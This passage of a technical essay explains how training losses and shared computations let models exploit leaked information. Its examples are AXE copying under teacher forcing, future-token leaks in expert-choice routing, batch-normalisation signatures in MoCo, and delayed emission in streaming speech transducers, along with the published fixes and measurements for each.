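Under the trivial alignment, step 2 should predict "you". The model doesn't rank that word among its top four predictions, and gives it so low a probability that the ordinary cross entropy at that step is above 10 nats. The AXE loss is almost zero because AXE aligns step 1 with a blank and step 2 with "thank", which is already in the input. From step 2 on, the model only has to output the last token it received, and it can ignore the German sentence.

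After the shift, six targets remain for five predictions, so AXE uses the sixth prediction twice, for the full stop and for the end marker. The probabilities of these two tokens add up to at most 1, so their product is at most 1/4, and the loss on the pair is at least 2 ln 2, about 1.39 nats. In the example, the first five predictions together contribute 0.014 nats and the sixth contributes 1.46, about 99% of the total.

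Each sentence incurs this loss once, whatever its length, so the lowest average loss for a copying model is 2 ln 2 / n for a target of n tokens. English sentences in the dataset average about 30 tokens, which gives 0.046 nats per token, just below the loss that Haviv and colleagues observed. Copying thus accounts for nearly all of the model's apparent skill. A higher penalty for cloning would not have prevented copying. With δ at 5, the best split of the last prediction adds a loss of about 2.7 nats, or 0.09 nats per token in a 30-token sentence.

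The figure of 0.046 is itself suspicious, by the entropy argument set out earlier. To reach it without leaked information, a model would have to give the exact wording of a typical 30-token reference a probability of about 1/4, although most sentences of that length have many acceptable translations.

When the model is in use, the newest token in its input comes from its own output. At step 1 it outputs a blank, as it learned to do. At step 2 the newest token is that blank, so the model copies it, and it outputs another blank at every later step for the same reason.

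### Which losses a model can exploit in this way

The argument doesn't depend on the details of AXE. Under teacher forcing, prediction j receives the target tokens y₁ to yⱼ₋₁. If the loss can score prediction j against a target yᵢ with i < j, then yᵢ is among those tokens, and the model can give it a probability of 1 by copying:

pⱼ(yᵢ) = Pr(yᵢ | X, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁) = 1

Haviv and colleagues conclude that teacher forcing is incompatible with any latent alignment objective that allows such a match. Their derivation shows that a model can score nearly perfectly without translating, but not that training will find this solution. In the experiment with AXE, training found it within an epoch. A loss that allowed only a few such matches per sentence would leak only the matched tokens.

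Whether the input contains a leak depends on which target the loss uses. The input for prediction 3 includes "thank you", which is legitimate when the target is "for" because both words come before it. If the loss instead uses "you" as the target, the same input contains the answer.

At first sight, CTC seems to avoid the copying problem. Teacher forcing gives exactly as many predictions as target tokens, and CTC cannot use one prediction for two targets, so any prediction used for a blank or a repeat would leave a target token without one. The only possible alignment matches each prediction to the target token at the same position, which makes CTC the same as ordinary cross entropy.

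The exploit would return if CTC could choose among alignments. Haviv and colleagues describe, but do not run, a version with twice as many predictions, in which the program feeds in each target token twice. For the target "thank you", the newest tokens at the four steps would be nothing, "thank", "thank" and "you". A model that emits a blank and then copies would produce "blank, thank, thank, you", which collapses to the target. The loss could fall to zero because the first copy of the last token arrives before the last prediction. The comparison of i and j must account for the doubling. Prediction 3 can fairly be scored against the second target token, "you", because it has received only "thank", twice, but prediction 4 cannot, because it has already received "you".

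### Restricting the loss to causal alignments

To prevent the leak, Haviv and colleagues restricted AXE to causal alignments, in which prediction j may be scored only against a target yᵢ with i ≥ j. Such a target is at the prediction's own position or later in the sentence, so teacher forcing has not yet supplied it. For example, the input to prediction 2 contains only "thank", so the prediction may be scored against "you" or "for" but not against "thank".

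After training with this restriction, AXE chose the trivial alignment for 98% of validation sentences. In the other 2%, the alignment differed only slightly, typically by one delimiter and one cloned prediction near each other. For example, the loss might score prediction 2 against both "you" and "for", count prediction 3 as a blank, and return to the trivial alignment at "listening".

It isn't hard to see why such detours are rare. This one is cheaper than the trivial alignment only if

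p₂(for) × p₃(blank) > p₃(for)

The model has received "you" by prediction 3 but not by prediction 2, so it can usually predict "for" much better at prediction 3. At prediction 2, it must also split its probability between two words. Once a model can no longer use tokens it has already received, departing from the trivial alignment mostly means predicting words with less information. Teacher forcing had already removed the problem AXE was built to solve, as the "very small" example shows.

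The restricted loss is therefore almost the same as cross entropy, and its added flexibility brings almost no benefit. Haviv and colleagues support this only with the chosen alignments. They give no BLEU score for the restricted model, so its translation quality could be slightly better or worse. The experiment also covers only one language pair, one small dataset and one architecture. The copying is unlikely to depend on any of these, since none of them appears in the derivation, but the 98% figure might well differ for languages with freer word order or for other tasks.

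### Alignment losses on models that do not receive the target

Yan and colleagues also asked whether CTC can help autoregressive translation, and found that it can. They applied CTC to the encoder and still trained the decoder with teacher forcing and cross entropy. The encoder's input is the source sentence, which doesn't contain the English words, so no alignment can turn the task into copying. The training loss was a weighted sum of the CTC and cross entropy losses. They identify this as the key difference from the experiment with AXE, in which the alignment loss replaced cross entropy.

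On IWSLT'14 German–English, joint training with CTC raised the score from 32.8 to 33.6 BLEU when the decoder translated alone, and to 34.1 when the CTC probabilities also helped to choose the words. On Spanish–English, the score rose from 39.0 to 39.5 and then 39.9. The CTC branch alone reached only 27.3 on German–English, so its benefit seems to come from complementing the decoder. The jointly trained decoder attended to the source in a more orderly way. It also coped better when the researchers pushed it towards longer outputs, which made the ordinary models deteriorate rapidly. Joint training required more computation because the encoder had to lengthen its internal sequence for CTC. The more accurate way of combining the two branches was also slower when the search considered many candidate translations.

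The method includes an additional CTC term that rewards an intermediate layer of the encoder for reproducing the source text. This is not a leak, because the source text is also available when the model is used. Adding only this term raised the German–English validation score from 32.1 to 34.1 BLEU.

CTC has also been used with large language models. In *Speculative Decoding with CTC-based Draft Model for LLM Inference Acceleration*, Wen, Gui and Feng (2024) trained a small parallel model to draft the next few tokens, which the large autoregressive model then accepts or rejects. The large model's weights stay fixed, so it can't learn to copy from the alignment loss. With Vicuna-7B, an open language model, text generation on a set of conversational questions ran 2.78 times as fast as without drafting, compared with 2.13 times for Medusa, an earlier drafting method. The comparison doesn't isolate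 the effect of CTC, because the new drafter also had a more powerful architecture than Medusa's.

The original motivation has since reappeared in masked diffusion language models, which write text by filling in hidden tokens in parallel over several rounds. *Reconsidering Positional Supervision in Masked Diffusion Language Model Training* reports that shifting as little as 1% of the generated tokens by one position substantially reduced how often judges preferred the answers of one such model, LLaDA-8B-Instruct. Fine-tuning with a modified form of CTC gave better results than fine-tuning with cross entropy on all four open-ended writing benchmarks. As with AXE in 2020, the gain occurred in a parallel model, which has to predict tokens that are hidden in its input.

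### Training on the model's own words

The other fix is to stop giving the decoder the correct prefix. If the decoder receives its own earlier output instead, copying it helps only where the model has already produced the right word by itself.

Scheduled sampling, which Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2015, is a partial fix. During training it gradually replaces correct words in the prefix with the model's own, but it still uses the trivial alignment, scoring each prediction against the reference word at the same position. Xu, Niu and Carpuat point out in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) that this can mislead the model, because the next reference word is often the wrong one to predict once the model's own words have put the sentence out of step with the reference.

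Two years before the AXE experiment, they combined the model's own prefixes with a flexible alignment. The model first samples a whole translation ỹ. For each reference word yₜ, the loss then takes a weighted average of the probabilities that the word receives at all positions j of that sample:

P(y | x) = ∏ₜ Σⱼ aₜⱼ · p(yₜ | ỹ₁, …, ỹⱼ₋₁, x)

The weights aₜⱼ come from the similarity between the reference word and the model's internal state at position j. This loss allows i < j, but the prefix contains sampled words instead of reference words, so the leak is gone. Xu and colleagues added the loss to ordinary cross entropy and used it to fine-tune models already trained in the usual way. On IWSLT'14 German–English, with an older type of network, the score rose from 27.41 to 27.94 BLEU, compared with 27.47 for scheduled sampling. Vietnamese–English gained a full point. A flexible alignment can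 therefore help an autoregressive model, though by much less than AXE helped parallel ones.

Štefánik, Kadlčík and Sojka (2022), in *Soft Alignment Objectives for Robust Adaptation of Language Generation*, took a similar approach to a different problem, which is that a translation model that learns a specialised field, such as medicine, tends to get worse at everything else. Their SeqAlign objective samples ten translations from the model for each sentence and uses them as prefixes. At each step, it compares the model's leading candidates for the next token with the whole reference text and gives each candidate a target value based on its closest match in meaning, regardless of position. Their TokenAlign objective uses the same kind of target but keeps teacher forcing.

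They adapted existing models to six fields and measured the average change in BLEU relative to the model before adaptation:

| Objective | Prefix | Same field | Other fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross entropy | correct words | +8.3% | −26.9% |
| TokenAlign | correct words | +8.2% | −3.3% |
| SeqAlign | model's own words | +3.7% | −1.4% |
| SeqAlign with random targets | model's own words | +3% | −6% |

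The last row is a control in which the targets carried no information. It kept most of the robustness, so exposure to its own output helped the model in other fields more than the alignment did. SeqAlign also did badly on small datasets. On the Bible, with 62,000 sentence pairs, it lowered the score by 23% in the field it was meant to learn.

Štefánik and colleagues replaced the dynamic program with similarity in meaning and added their objectives to ordinary cross entropy, so their work doesn't directly test the remedy that the AXE experiment suggests. Even SeqAlign kept teacher forcing in part of its loss. TokenAlign rewards words that resemble any part of the reference, including words the model has already received, so a model could earn some of that reward by copying. It did not collapse, probably because the cross entropy term still penalises repeating the last word instead of predicting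 the next.

Haviv and colleagues left open whether a successor to teacher forcing might make alignment losses useful for autoregressive models. No successor has displaced it, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) still describes teacher forcing as the implicit standard for language models. The paper's own method stays close to it, blending each correct token in the input with an average of the tokens to which the model gave high probability at that point. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a model with two billion parameters solved 49.3% after this training, compared with 44.7% after ordinary teacher forcing and 46.4% after scheduled sampling. A method that departs much further from teacher forcing, by feeding the model's internal states back in place of written reasoning steps, reached 13.6%. Soft teacher forcing changes only the input and keeps the usual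 loss, which scores each prediction against the token at its own position.

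## Controlled experiments: leaks through computations shared across tokens or examples

The translation model learned to copy because its loss was faulty. Information can also leak when the loss is ordinary cross entropy and the attention mask is correct, because the mask restricts only attention. It doesn't affect other steps that process several tokens or examples together, such as routing tokens to experts or normalising a batch.

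### How a router assigns tokens to experts

A transformer passes each token through feed-forward networks, which hold many of the model's weights. A mixture of experts replaces some of these networks with many parallel ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. The model can then have far more weights without doing more computation per token. A small router scores every expert for each token, and a routing rule uses the scores to assign tokens to experts.

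Under token choice, each token goes to the experts for which it has the highest scores. The choice depends only on the token's own representation, which the mask has kept free of information from later tokens. But the load can be very uneven. In an example from *Expert-Choice Routing Enables Adaptive Computation in Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), token choice sends one, four and one of six tokens to three experts. If the experts run on separate processors, two of them have to wait for the busiest. A router can also end up using only a few experts, which leaves the rest almost untrained. The usual remedy is an extra loss term that rewards an even load, but it interferes with learning to predict text.

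In 2022, Zhou and colleagues proposed expert choice, in which each expert takes a fixed number of its highest-scoring tokens from a pool. The three experts in the example would get two tokens each. The pool may be part of a text, a whole text or a batch of many texts. The fixed number gives every expert the same load, and a token may get several experts or none, so the model can use more computation on some tokens than on others. But whether an expert takes a token depends on every other token in the pool, including tokens that come later in the text.

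### A leak with two tokens

Suppose a text begins with "thank" and continues with "you" or "goodness", each with probability 1/2. One expert takes one of the text's first two tokens. The router gives "thank" a score of 0.5.

| Second token | Its score | Token the expert takes | Path of "thank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| you | 0.7 | you | skips the expert |
| goodness | 0.3 | thank | goes through the expert |

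The expert's output becomes part of the model's internal state at the first position, so later layers can learn to predict "goodness" when that output is present and "you" when it is missing. This lowers the minimum possible loss from 1 bit to 0, even though the first position never attends to the second. When the model generates text, "thank" has no competitor yet. If the expert then always processes "thank", the model confidently predicts "goodness" every time.

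### How much the assignments could carry

Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, calculated how much information could travel this way. Most of them worked at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. Let a layer have N experts, let each token go to K of them on average, and let R = K/N. From a pool of T tokens, each expert takes RT. The number of ways to do this is the binomial coefficient C(T, RT), which is a product of RT factors above the line divided by RT factors below it. Each factor above the line is greater than (1 − R)T and each factor below it is at most RT, so

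C(T, RT) > ((1 − R)/R)^(RT)

The logarithm to base 2 gives the bits that one expert's selection can carry. Multiplying by the N experts and dividing by the T tokens gives more than

K log₂((1 − R)/R) bits per token per layer

With 16 experts and two per token, R is 1/8 and the formula gives 2 log₂ 7, or about 5.6 bits per layer. Nine such layers give about 50 bits. Naming one token in a vocabulary of 32,000 takes only about 15 bits, so the assignments can carry more than enough information to identify the next token. The inequality is also loose, since the exact count in a large pool is about 8.7 bits per layer, or 78 bits for nine layers.

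A model may use very little of this capacity. Much of a token's assignment reflects its own content, which is legitimate information. Training also has no direct way to build the code in the two-token example, because a small change in the score of "you" usually leaves the selection unchanged. Gradient descent therefore gets no signal that a higher score would help by pushing "thank" out. Later layers can still learn to exploit any correlation the router happens to produce.

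### Testing whether a model uses the leak

To test whether a model uses the leaked information, Wang and colleagues trained a two-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, using expert choice with pools of 512, 2,048 or 8,192 tokens. Each text was 2,048 tokens long, so the smallest pool was a quarter of a text. The loss was about 10% lower with pools of 512, although smaller pools should leave it unchanged or raise it slightly, because they restrict the experts more by making each one fill its quota from every quarter of every text.

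Wang and colleagues then shuffled the tokens in each batch before dividing them into pools of 512. The pools were the same size as before, but most of a token's competitors now came from elsewhere in the batch, and the abnormal drop in loss disappeared. Small pools therefore lowered the loss only when they contained a token's neighbours.

The capacity per token is almost the same for all three pool sizes, so the formula can't explain why only the smallest pool produced the drop. A more likely reason is dilution. Replacing one token in a pool can change an expert's decision about at most one other token, the one at the margin of selection. That token is always the neighbour in a pool of two, but is usually far away in a pool of thousands. The experiment shows that the model learned to use the leak, but it measured only the training loss, so it doesn't show how much worse the model would be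 without the later tokens.

Yu, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Language Modeling with Sparse all-MLP*, had already encountered a cruder routing leak in a language model without attention. Their router assigned slices of the whole text, each containing one internal value from every token, so it used later tokens for every decision. Masking could not prevent this, because each slice gets a single score for the entire text. This router achieved the lowest perplexity of the three they compared (perplexity is the exponential of the loss in nats, so lower is better).

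They tried two past-only replacements. One assigned the slices by a fixed rule. The other used the first 20% of a text to choose the experts and trained the model to predict only the remaining 80%. With the fixed rule, the model reached a perplexity of 13.46, compared with 13.57 for the best of four mixture-of-experts transformers trained with the same amount of computation. The past-only design was therefore still competitive, and the leaky router's advantage over its replacements did not show which design was better.

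### A second way to count the leak

*Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the leak to exclude information that past tokens already supply. In expert choice, the pool of tokens sets a cutoff for each expert, and the expert takes every token that scores above it. If the cutoff were known in advance, a router could assign each token as it arrived, without using the rest of the pool.

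Their definition generalises this. Let r₁, …, r_T be the scores that one expert's tokens receive, and let zₜ be 1 if the expert takes token t and 0 otherwise. Suppose that someone who has seen all the scores may give a piece of advice A in advance. The advice is sufficient if a past-only rule can reproduce every decision from it:

zₜ = gₜ(r₁, …, rₜ, A) for every t

The future information leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the smallest number of different values A needs to have. This is the length in bits of the shortest sufficient advice.

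The cutoff itself is sufficient advice. If the computer stores it in b bits, the leak is at most b bits per expert for the whole pool, however many tokens the pool contains. (Breaking ties between equal scores can add a few bits.) With 16-bit cutoffs, nine layers of 16 experts could leak at most 2,304 bits per pool:

| Tokens in the pool | Upper limit on the leak, in bits per token |
|---|---|
| 512 | 4.5 |
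| 2,048 | 1.1 |
| 8,192 | 0.28 |
| 524,288 | 0.004 |

These figures are also upper bounds on how far the leak can lower the minimum average loss. They are far below 50 bits because DeepSeek's formula counts every possible selection pattern, including the part of the selection determined by each token's own score.

Sun and colleagues show that the leak could reach the full combinatorial count if scores had unlimited precision. In their construction, each token's score is halfway between the highest score rejected so far and the lowest score accepted, so each decision reveals a new binary digit of the cutoff that earlier tokens could not have supplied. By the thirtieth token, the scores would have to differ by less than a billionth of their range, which ordinary 16-bit numbers can't represent. The 50-bit figure is therefore a correct count of patterns but far too high an estimate of what real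 hardware can leak from a large pool.

### Balancing the load with earlier batches

Both groups also propose routing rules that avoid the leak by using only statistics from earlier batches. Wang and colleagues keep token choice but add a bias to each expert's scores when selecting experts. After each batch, the training program lowers the bias by 0.001 for experts that received too many tokens and raises it by 0.001 for those that received too few. The load in the current text would be more up to date, but it depends on later tokens.

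Wang and colleagues call the method loss-free balancing because it needs no extra term in the loss. In a model with three billion parameters, the busiest expert handled on average 4% more than an even share, compared with 52% when an extra loss term was used for balancing. Perplexity was 7.92 instead of 7.97. The method therefore avoided the leak without performing worse than the usual one, but they left expert choice out of the comparison because of its leak.

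Sun and colleagues start from expert choice instead. Under their rule, expert threshold routing, each expert keeps a running average of its cutoffs in earlier batches and takes any token that scores above that average. A token's assignment then depends on its own score and a stored number, both in training and in use. Because the average is unreliable at first, the model trains with ordinary expert choice for the first 4,000 steps. With threshold routing, the load across experts is even on average but no longer exactly even in each batch.

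They compared the rules in a model with 575 million parameters, trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web text. For validation, they replaced the pools of the expert choice models with stored cutoffs, so the validation losses (in nats) measure how well these models do without later tokens.

| Routing | Tokens in the pool | Training loss | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No routing (one network for all tokens) | – | – | 3.002 |
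| Token choice, extra loss term | – | – | 2.892 |
| Token choice, loss-free balancing | – | – | 2.898 |
| Expert choice | 2k | 2.874 | 2.910 |
| Expert choice | 8k | 2.844 | 2.845 |
| Expert choice | 64k | 2.836 | 2.841 |
| Expert choice | 512k | 2.840 | 2.843 |
| Expert threshold | – | – | 2.844 |

With pools of 2k tokens, validation loss was 0.036 higher than training loss, while with larger pools the two differed by at most 0.005. Sun and colleagues attribute the larger gap to noise, because a cutoff based on so few tokens varies considerably from pool to pool and a stored average therefore often gives different assignments. A leak could also contribute, but a model that gained much from later tokens should have had an unusually low training loss, and this one had the highest of the four. Shuffling tokens among the small pools would help separate the two explanations, because it would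 weaken the leak without changing the pool size.

In a larger model, with 2.4 billion parameters, expert threshold routing reached a loss of 2.620, compared with 2.621 for expert choice with pools of 256k tokens and 2.687 for token choice. Token choice would have needed about 1.6 times as many training tokens to match expert threshold routing. Token choice used an extra loss term here, so this experiment doesn't compare expert threshold routing with loss-free balancing. The advantage over token choice probably comes from letting the amount of computation vary between tokens, which expert choice also does. The comparison with expert choice is therefore a better measure of the past-only restriction's effect, and it suggests that the restriction barely changes the loss.

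### Is the leak fatal?

Wang and colleagues call future token leakage "fatal", arguing that it destroys a model's ability to generalise and prevents reliable evaluation. They are right about evaluation, because a validation loss computed with expert choice over whole pools contains the same leak.

The claim about generalisation is too broad, because expert choice models trained with pools of 8k tokens or more kept almost all of their accuracy when the later tokens were removed. The model trained with pools of 2k tokens was only slightly worse than token choice and well ahead of the model without experts. These results don't contradict DeepSeek's experiment, because the abnormal drop occurred with pools of 512 tokens, smaller than any in Sun and colleagues' sweep.

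The evidence on large pools comes from one group and from fairly small models. A larger model might learn to exploit a fainter signal, and the upper limit on the leak also rises with the number of layers and experts. With 60 layers of 256 experts and 16-bit cutoffs, the limit would be about 0.47 bits per token even in a pool of 524,288 tokens. No one has shown that a model would use that much, but the past-only rules remove the risk with so few drawbacks that there is little reason to take it.

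### Mixture-of-Depths: predicting the selection

*Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024) used the same kind of selection to decide which tokens a layer processes. In the best version, every second block of the transformer processed only 256 of the 2,048 tokens in a sequence, and the rest skipped it. For the same training computation, this improved the training objective by up to 1.5% over an ordinary transformer. But whether a token is among the top 256 depends on the tokens after it, so the model can't apply the rule when generating text.

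The first of two tested repairs adds a term to the loss that trains the router to output values above 0.5 for selected tokens and below 0.5 for others. In use, the router's output alone decides whether a token enters the block. The added term made the language modelling objective about 0.2–0.3% worse. The second repair trains a separate small network to predict the selection from the token's own representation. Its gradients don't reach the rest of the model, so it didn't affect the objective, and it didn't noticeably slow training.

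Both repairs leave the leak in place during training, so they work only if the model has come to rely on it very little. The prediction accuracy, which passed 97% early in training and quickly reached 99%, suggests little reliance. Always predicting "not selected" would already be right 87.5% of the time, but the accuracy still limits how much could leak. With an error rate of 1–3%, the token's own representation leaves at most 0.08–0.19 bits of uncertainty about each selection. When Raposo and colleagues switched to the predictor on 500 million held-out tokens, the models did only slightly worse.

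*Mixture-of-Recursions* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) considered the same two repairs for a model that sends some tokens through a shared block of layers several times. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) instead keeps token choice and looks for a way to vary the computation within it.

In token choice, programs often limit how many tokens an expert may take and drop the surplus. Raposo and colleagues note that tokens earlier in the sequence often get priority, in which case later tokens can't displace them. If a program dropped the lowest-scoring tokens instead, a later token could displace an earlier one, as in expert choice.

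Expert choice creates no leak in diffusion language models, which process the whole sequence in every round of filling in tokens, in training and in use. The router therefore has the same kind of input in both, and the tokens to be predicted are hidden from it. Zhang and colleagues found that expert choice reached a given training loss in 10.6 hours, compared with 20.7 for token choice, mainly because the even load kept all the processors busy.

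### Batch normalisation: a leak between examples

Information can also leak between separate examples, which have no order. Batch normalisation, long a standard part of image networks, rescales each internal value using its mean and spread over the examples that the network processes together, so the output for one photograph depends slightly on the others in its batch.

He, Fan and colleagues encountered such a leak while developing MoCo, a method for training image networks without labels (*Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, 2019). MoCo takes two random crops of each photograph. One network turns the first crop into a list of numbers called the query, and another turns the second crop into a key. The task is to pick the matching key from a large set that also contains keys from earlier batches, and the loss is cross entropy over the candidate keys. Learning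 to tell matching pairs from non-matching ones is called contrastive learning. Doing this well should require the networks to learn what the photographs show.

The training program divided each batch of 256 photographs among eight processors, and each processor applied batch normalisation to its own 32. A query and its matching key were therefore normalised with the same group of photographs, while the other keys had been normalised with different groups. Kaiming He and colleagues suggest that the group's statistics acted as a "signature" in both outputs, so the network could find the right key by matching signatures, whatever the photographs showed. Accuracy on the matching task quickly rose above 99.9%, while accuracy at classifying photographs, which they tracked as a check, soon fell.

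They fixed this by shuffling the photographs among the processors before computing the keys, then restoring the order afterwards. The statistics for each query and its key then came from different groups, and the network learned useful features again. A variant of the method that took all its keys from earlier batches never had the problem, which supports their explanation.

*Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) describes a more direct test. The researchers trained an image classifier on batches of 32 that always contained two photographs from each of 16 classes, so every photograph had one partner with the same label. The classifier learned to use the partner, so it did well on new batches with the same pattern and badly on randomly drawn ones.

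The same paper reports a case that arises in ordinary practice. Mask R-CNN, a system that finds objects in photographs, classifies many regions of each photograph, and regions from the same photograph carry information about one another. The researchers scored versions of it by average precision, a measure of detection accuracy from 0 to 100:

| Normalisation in the part that classifies regions | Average precision |
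|---|---|
| Regions from one photograph at a time | 30.7 |
| Regions from two photographs at a time | 40.1 |
| Regions shuffled among processors | 41.7 |
| None | 41.1 |

The leak lowered the score by 11 points. Mixing in a second photograph recovered most of that loss, much as larger pools weakened the leak in expert choice. Normalising over all the processors together worked as well as shuffling. Another remedy in contrastive learning is to replace the current batch's statistics with a moving average from earlier batches. Sun and colleagues point out that their stored cutoffs apply the same principle to routing.

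Layer normalisation, which uses only values from a single example, has since replaced batch normalisation in the main network of many vision models. *An Empirical Study of Training Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which applied a later version of MoCo to transformers, notes that these models have no batch normalisation by default. The paper used it only in the small networks attached to their outputs. *DINOv3* (2025), a method for training vision models without labels, applies layer normalisation to the main network's outputs.

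DINOv3 still has one step that works across examples, the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which balances how often a batch's targets fall into each of many learned categories. *Growing to See* (2026), which follows the public DINOv3 recipe, applies the algorithm to the targets that a teacher network produces for a student network. The student's predictions don't pass through it, so the algorithm gives the student no batch statistics to use as a signature.

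## Measured trade-offs: speech recognisers that wait for more audio

The leaks described so far gave a model information it would lack in use. Speech recognisers that transcribe while someone is still talking have a related problem. They can get the extra information in use, but only by waiting for it. Their usual training loss doesn't measure how soon a word appears, so they learn to wait for more audio before writing it.

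### The transducer loss

Many streaming recognisers are transducers, a design that Alex Graves introduced in 2012. An encoder turns the audio into a series of frames, often 30 or 40 milliseconds (ms) apart. A prediction network summarises the tokens output so far. A joint network combines one frame with that summary and assigns a probability to every next token and to a blank. The recogniser stays at the same frame until it outputs a blank, then moves to the next frame.

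The possible alignments form a lattice, with frames along the horizontal axis and tokens up the vertical axis. At node (t, u), the recogniser has reached frame t and written the first u tokens of the correct transcript. It goes up with probability y(t, u), by writing the next correct token, or right with probability b(t, u), by giving a blank. Each path from the bottom left corner to the top right is an alignment. As with CTC, the loss is minus the logarithm of the summed probability of all alignments, and dynamic programming computes the sum:

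α(t, u) = α(t, u−1) · y(t, u−1) + α(t−1, u) · b(t−1, u)

Here α(t, u) is the total probability of reaching the node. Unlike CTC, a transducer conditions each token on the earlier ones.

Transducers train with teacher forcing, but they can't copy their input as the translation model did, because at node (t, u) the prediction network has received only the first u correct tokens, and the loss scores the output only against token u + 1 or a blank. Alignments can differ only in when each token is emitted.

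Suppose a speaker says "four". The first frame fits "four" and "forty" equally well, and the second shows which word it is. A model that writes a word at the first frame can give "four" a probability of only 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. A model that gives a blank first and writes "four" at the second frame can bring its loss close to zero. If the first frame were clear, both models could reach a loss near zero, and training would not favour the one that writes earlier. Mahadeokar, Shangguan and colleagues (2020), in *Alignment Restricted Streaming Recurrent Neural Network Transducer*, point out that the sum over alignments in the training loss even includes the one that writes every token at the last step.

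### Why late writing is not a leak

When the recogniser outputs "four" at the second frame, it has received that frame, both in training and in use. Its loss on new recordings is a fair measure of its accuracy, and it passes the prefix-invariance test. The fault is closer to that of the boat in CoastRunners, because the designers wanted text that was both accurate and prompt, but the loss measured only accuracy.

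A past-only encoder limits each frame to the audio heard so far, but the model can still wait and write a word at a later frame. Writing every word d frames late lowers the minimum achievable loss by the amount of information that the d extra frames add about the word. The delay therefore recovers some of the information that the past-only restriction removed.

Mahadeokar and colleagues trained three encoders with the same loss on LibriSpeech, about 1,000 hours of English audiobooks. LibriSpeech has an easier test set, test-clean, and a harder one, test-other. Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. Emission delay is the time from the end of a word in the audio to the frame at which the model outputs it.

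| Future audio available to the encoder | Mean delay (ms) | Word error rate, test-clean | Word error rate, test-other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole recording | −260 | 2.74% | 6.9% |
| Within 1.28-second chunks, plus 200 ms | −130 | 3.3% | 8.4% |
| None | 260 | 4.66% | 11.7% |

Only the encoder without future audio learned to delay its output. *Transformer Transducer* (Tripathi, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports the same contrast on Google's voice-search data. A model with full context had an error rate of 4.8% and a mean delay of 60 ms, while a streaming model had an error rate of 6.1% and a mean delay of 982 ms.

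In *Delay-Penalized Transducer for Low-Latency Streaming ASR*, Kang, Yao and colleagues (2022) found that their streaming model's mean delay kept growing during training, as one would expect if the model gradually learns to improve its predictions by waiting for later frames.

### A penalty on each emission

Kang and colleagues added a term to the loss that makes late alignments less attractive. Let sᵢ be the log-probability of alignment i, and wᵢ its share of the total probability of all alignments. Ordinary training raises log Σ exp(sᵢ), whose derivative with respect to sᵢ is wᵢ, so it strengthens each alignment in proportion to its present share. The added term is λ Σ dᵢwᵢ, where λ is a small constant and dᵢ is larger for alignments that write their tokens earlier. The derivative becomes

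wᵢ (1 + λ(dᵢ − d̄))

where d̄ is the average of dᵢ, weighted by the shares. For small λ, the bracket is almost equal to exp(λ(dᵢ − d̄)). The new derivative is therefore almost the one that ordinary training would give if each sᵢ were sᵢ + λdᵢ. Since dᵢ is a sum over the tokens of the alignment, the program can apply the penalty one emission at a time. In a recording of T frames, numbered from 0, it adds

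λ((T − 1)/2 − t)

to the log-probability of writing any token at frame t. Measuring from the middle frame keeps the loss at roughly its usual size and has no effect on training, because every alignment writes the same number of tokens. What matters is that putting off one token by one frame lowers the alignment's score by λ. With 40 ms frames and a λ of 0.006, a delay of one second costs 0.15 nats per token.

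They tried the penalty on two encoders. The Conformer, which combines attention with convolution, processed the audio in chunks of 640 ms. The LSTM, a recurrent network, had no future audio at all. On test-clean the results were:

| λ | Conformer, error rate | Conformer, mean delay (ms) | LSTM, error rate | LSTM, mean delay (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.40% | 373 | 3.78% | 418 |
| 0.0015 | 3.42% | 213 | 3.82% | 316 |
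| 0.0030 | 3.70% | 102 | 3.86% | 257 |
| 0.0060 | 3.74% | −3 | 4.11% | 206 |
| 0.0075 | 4.13% | −62 | 4.52% | 172 |
| 0.0100 | 4.67% | −93 | 4.53% | 148 |

Much of the original delay improved accuracy very little. Removing the first 160 ms of the Conformer's delay raised its error rate by 0.02 percentage points on test-clean, but by 0.35 points on test-other. Reducing the delay from 373 ms to −3 ms added 0.34 points, or one error in ten. Removing the last 90 ms added another 0.93 points.

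### How a delay can be negative

The Conformer's delay of −93 ms is possible mostly because every frame in a chunk can use the audio of the whole chunk. The model can attach a word to a frame that comes before the word while having already heard it. The user sees the word only once the chunk is complete, so when Kang and colleagues compared chunk sizes, they added half a chunk, 320 ms, to the delays. Measured this way, the Conformer's delay fell from 693 ms to 317 ms. A large chunk with a penalty gave a better trade-off than a small chunk. The LSTM has no chunk to look ahead in, and its mean delay never fell below 148 ms.

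A recogniser can also output a word before the speaker finishes it by guessing the rest. In *FastEmit*, Yu, Chiu and colleagues (2020) at Google used encoders with no future audio and measured a median delay of −120 ms for the last word of an utterance. They attribute the negative delay to models that make strong use of context. For example, a recogniser that has heard "thank you for lis" can write "listening" without the rest of the sound.

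### Restricting the window

Mahadeokar and colleagues had earlier taken a stricter approach. Instead of charging for delay, they removed late alignments from the sum. Each token u has a reference time aᵤ, and the loss keeps an alignment only if it writes every token between aᵤ − b_left and aᵤ + b_right. Outside that window, the program sets the probability of writing the token to zero. On LibriSpeech they set b_left to 0 and varied b_right, counted in frames:

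| b_right | Mean delay (ms) | Error rate, test-clean | Error rate, test-other |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 260 | 4.66% | 11.7% |
| 15 | 260 | 4.61% | 11.89% |
| 10 | 170 | 4.91% | 12.7% |
| 5 | 70 | 6.38% | 15.01% |
| 0 | −10 | 9.31% | 19.53% |

The widest window changed almost nothing, while the narrowest doubled the errors on test-clean. Because b_left was 0, these models couldn't output a token before its reference time, even when the token was already clear.

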